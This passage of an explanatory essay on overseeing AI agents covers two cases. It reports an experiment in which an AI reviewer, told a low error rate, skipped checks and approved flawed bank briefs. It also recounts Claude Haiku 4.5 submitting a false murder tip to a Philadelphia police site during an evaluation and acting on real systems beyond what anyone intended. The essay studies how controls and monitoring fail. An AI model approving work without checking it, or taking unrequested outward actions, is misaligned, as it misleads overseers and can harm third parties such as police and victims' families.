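| Reviews with no lookups, out of 40 | 0 | 29 | At least 26 |
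| Briefs that reached the client with an error | 0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

The misinformed reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft. That saved 21 minutes of checking but let through errors that caused an average loss of 135 minutes. The reviewer could still recognise errors, and it corrected the wrong figure in every review where it looked up a line that exposed it. Warning the reviewer did not help. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the model noted that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing.

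The danger for the bank is that the reviewer's instructions go out of date. If a vendor's update raises the assistant's error rate from 3% to 30% and nobody changes those instructions, the reviewer may go on approving letters without reading them. The simplest remedy is to tell the reviewer to check every claim, whatever the stated error rate. The whole experiment, with more than 500 sessions, cost under $10 at list prices, so the bank has little reason to limit lookups as it would limit an officer's time.

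The study also found a case in which review was a waste. Apart from the errors that Lijo planted, the drafting model's 140 briefs contained none. Adding the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the more capable model write the brief alone, with no gain in accuracy. As a rule of thumb, n correct drafts in a row put the error rate below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, so 140 correct drafts put it below about 2.1%. To skip review at its break-even error rate of 2.5%, the bank would first need someone to check about 120 letters in a row and find them all correct, and it would have to repeat this after each update.

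The results come from one reviewer model with explicit costs in its instructions, and Lijo says they are not direct evidence about people. Each faulty draft had one wrong number that a lookup would reveal. Such an error is easier to catch than an omission, which AI reviewers detected little better than chance in most of the designs Fox and colleagues tested. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and they can't show whether two models from the same company would make the same mistake. That is a serious possibility when one model drafts the bank's letters and the other approves them.

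### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites and systems in ways nobody intended. In some cases it ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form or reached restricted data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

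The best-documented case began on 18 July, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had instructed its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

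The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police, who first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The model had submitted the form 81 days earlier. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to The Business Times. They also reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

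The test had no control to stop the model from submitting forms. Because the model invented its own tasks, no person had asked for a tip or considered whether sending one was acceptable. A tester who saw a request to submit information about a murder would surely have refused it. But a test that covers many random pages would also produce many requests, most of them harmless, and people stop reading requests under those conditions. Software that let the model read live pages but blocked it from sending anything, or that gave it copies of the pages, would have stopped the tip without anyone having to review it.

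Monitoring and notification came late. Reviewing a daily list of the forms the model had sent to outside websites would have taken much less work than checking every page it visited, and the address PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com would have stood out. Anthropic could also have set a deadline for notifying the owners of affected sites, which matters most when the owner can still prevent harm. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those 81 days following a false lead.

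The control that did work was the message filter on the police tip line, which Anthropic had no say in. The police likewise had no say in how Anthropic tested its models. Reid and colleagues describe the public internet as an open environment for agents, where no central authority governs every party and many controls are outside the control of the organisation that deploys an agent. An organisation that deploys an agent there can't count on others to catch its mistakes.

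Anthropic says that it notified every government agency involved, briefed the White House and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It deserves some credit for openness, since the police would probably never have discovered where the tip came from. Heavy criticism of companies that report minor incidents may discourage others from reporting theirs. But when the company detects its own errors, judges their severity and chooses when to tell the people affected, accountability is weak by Bovens's definition, because the police could question Anthropic only after it decided to tell them.

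Anthropic has also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a firmer safeguard than retraining because it works even if the model misbehaves and nobody is watching. But it also makes the tests less realistic, so the company may learn less about how its agents behave on live websites before customers use them there.
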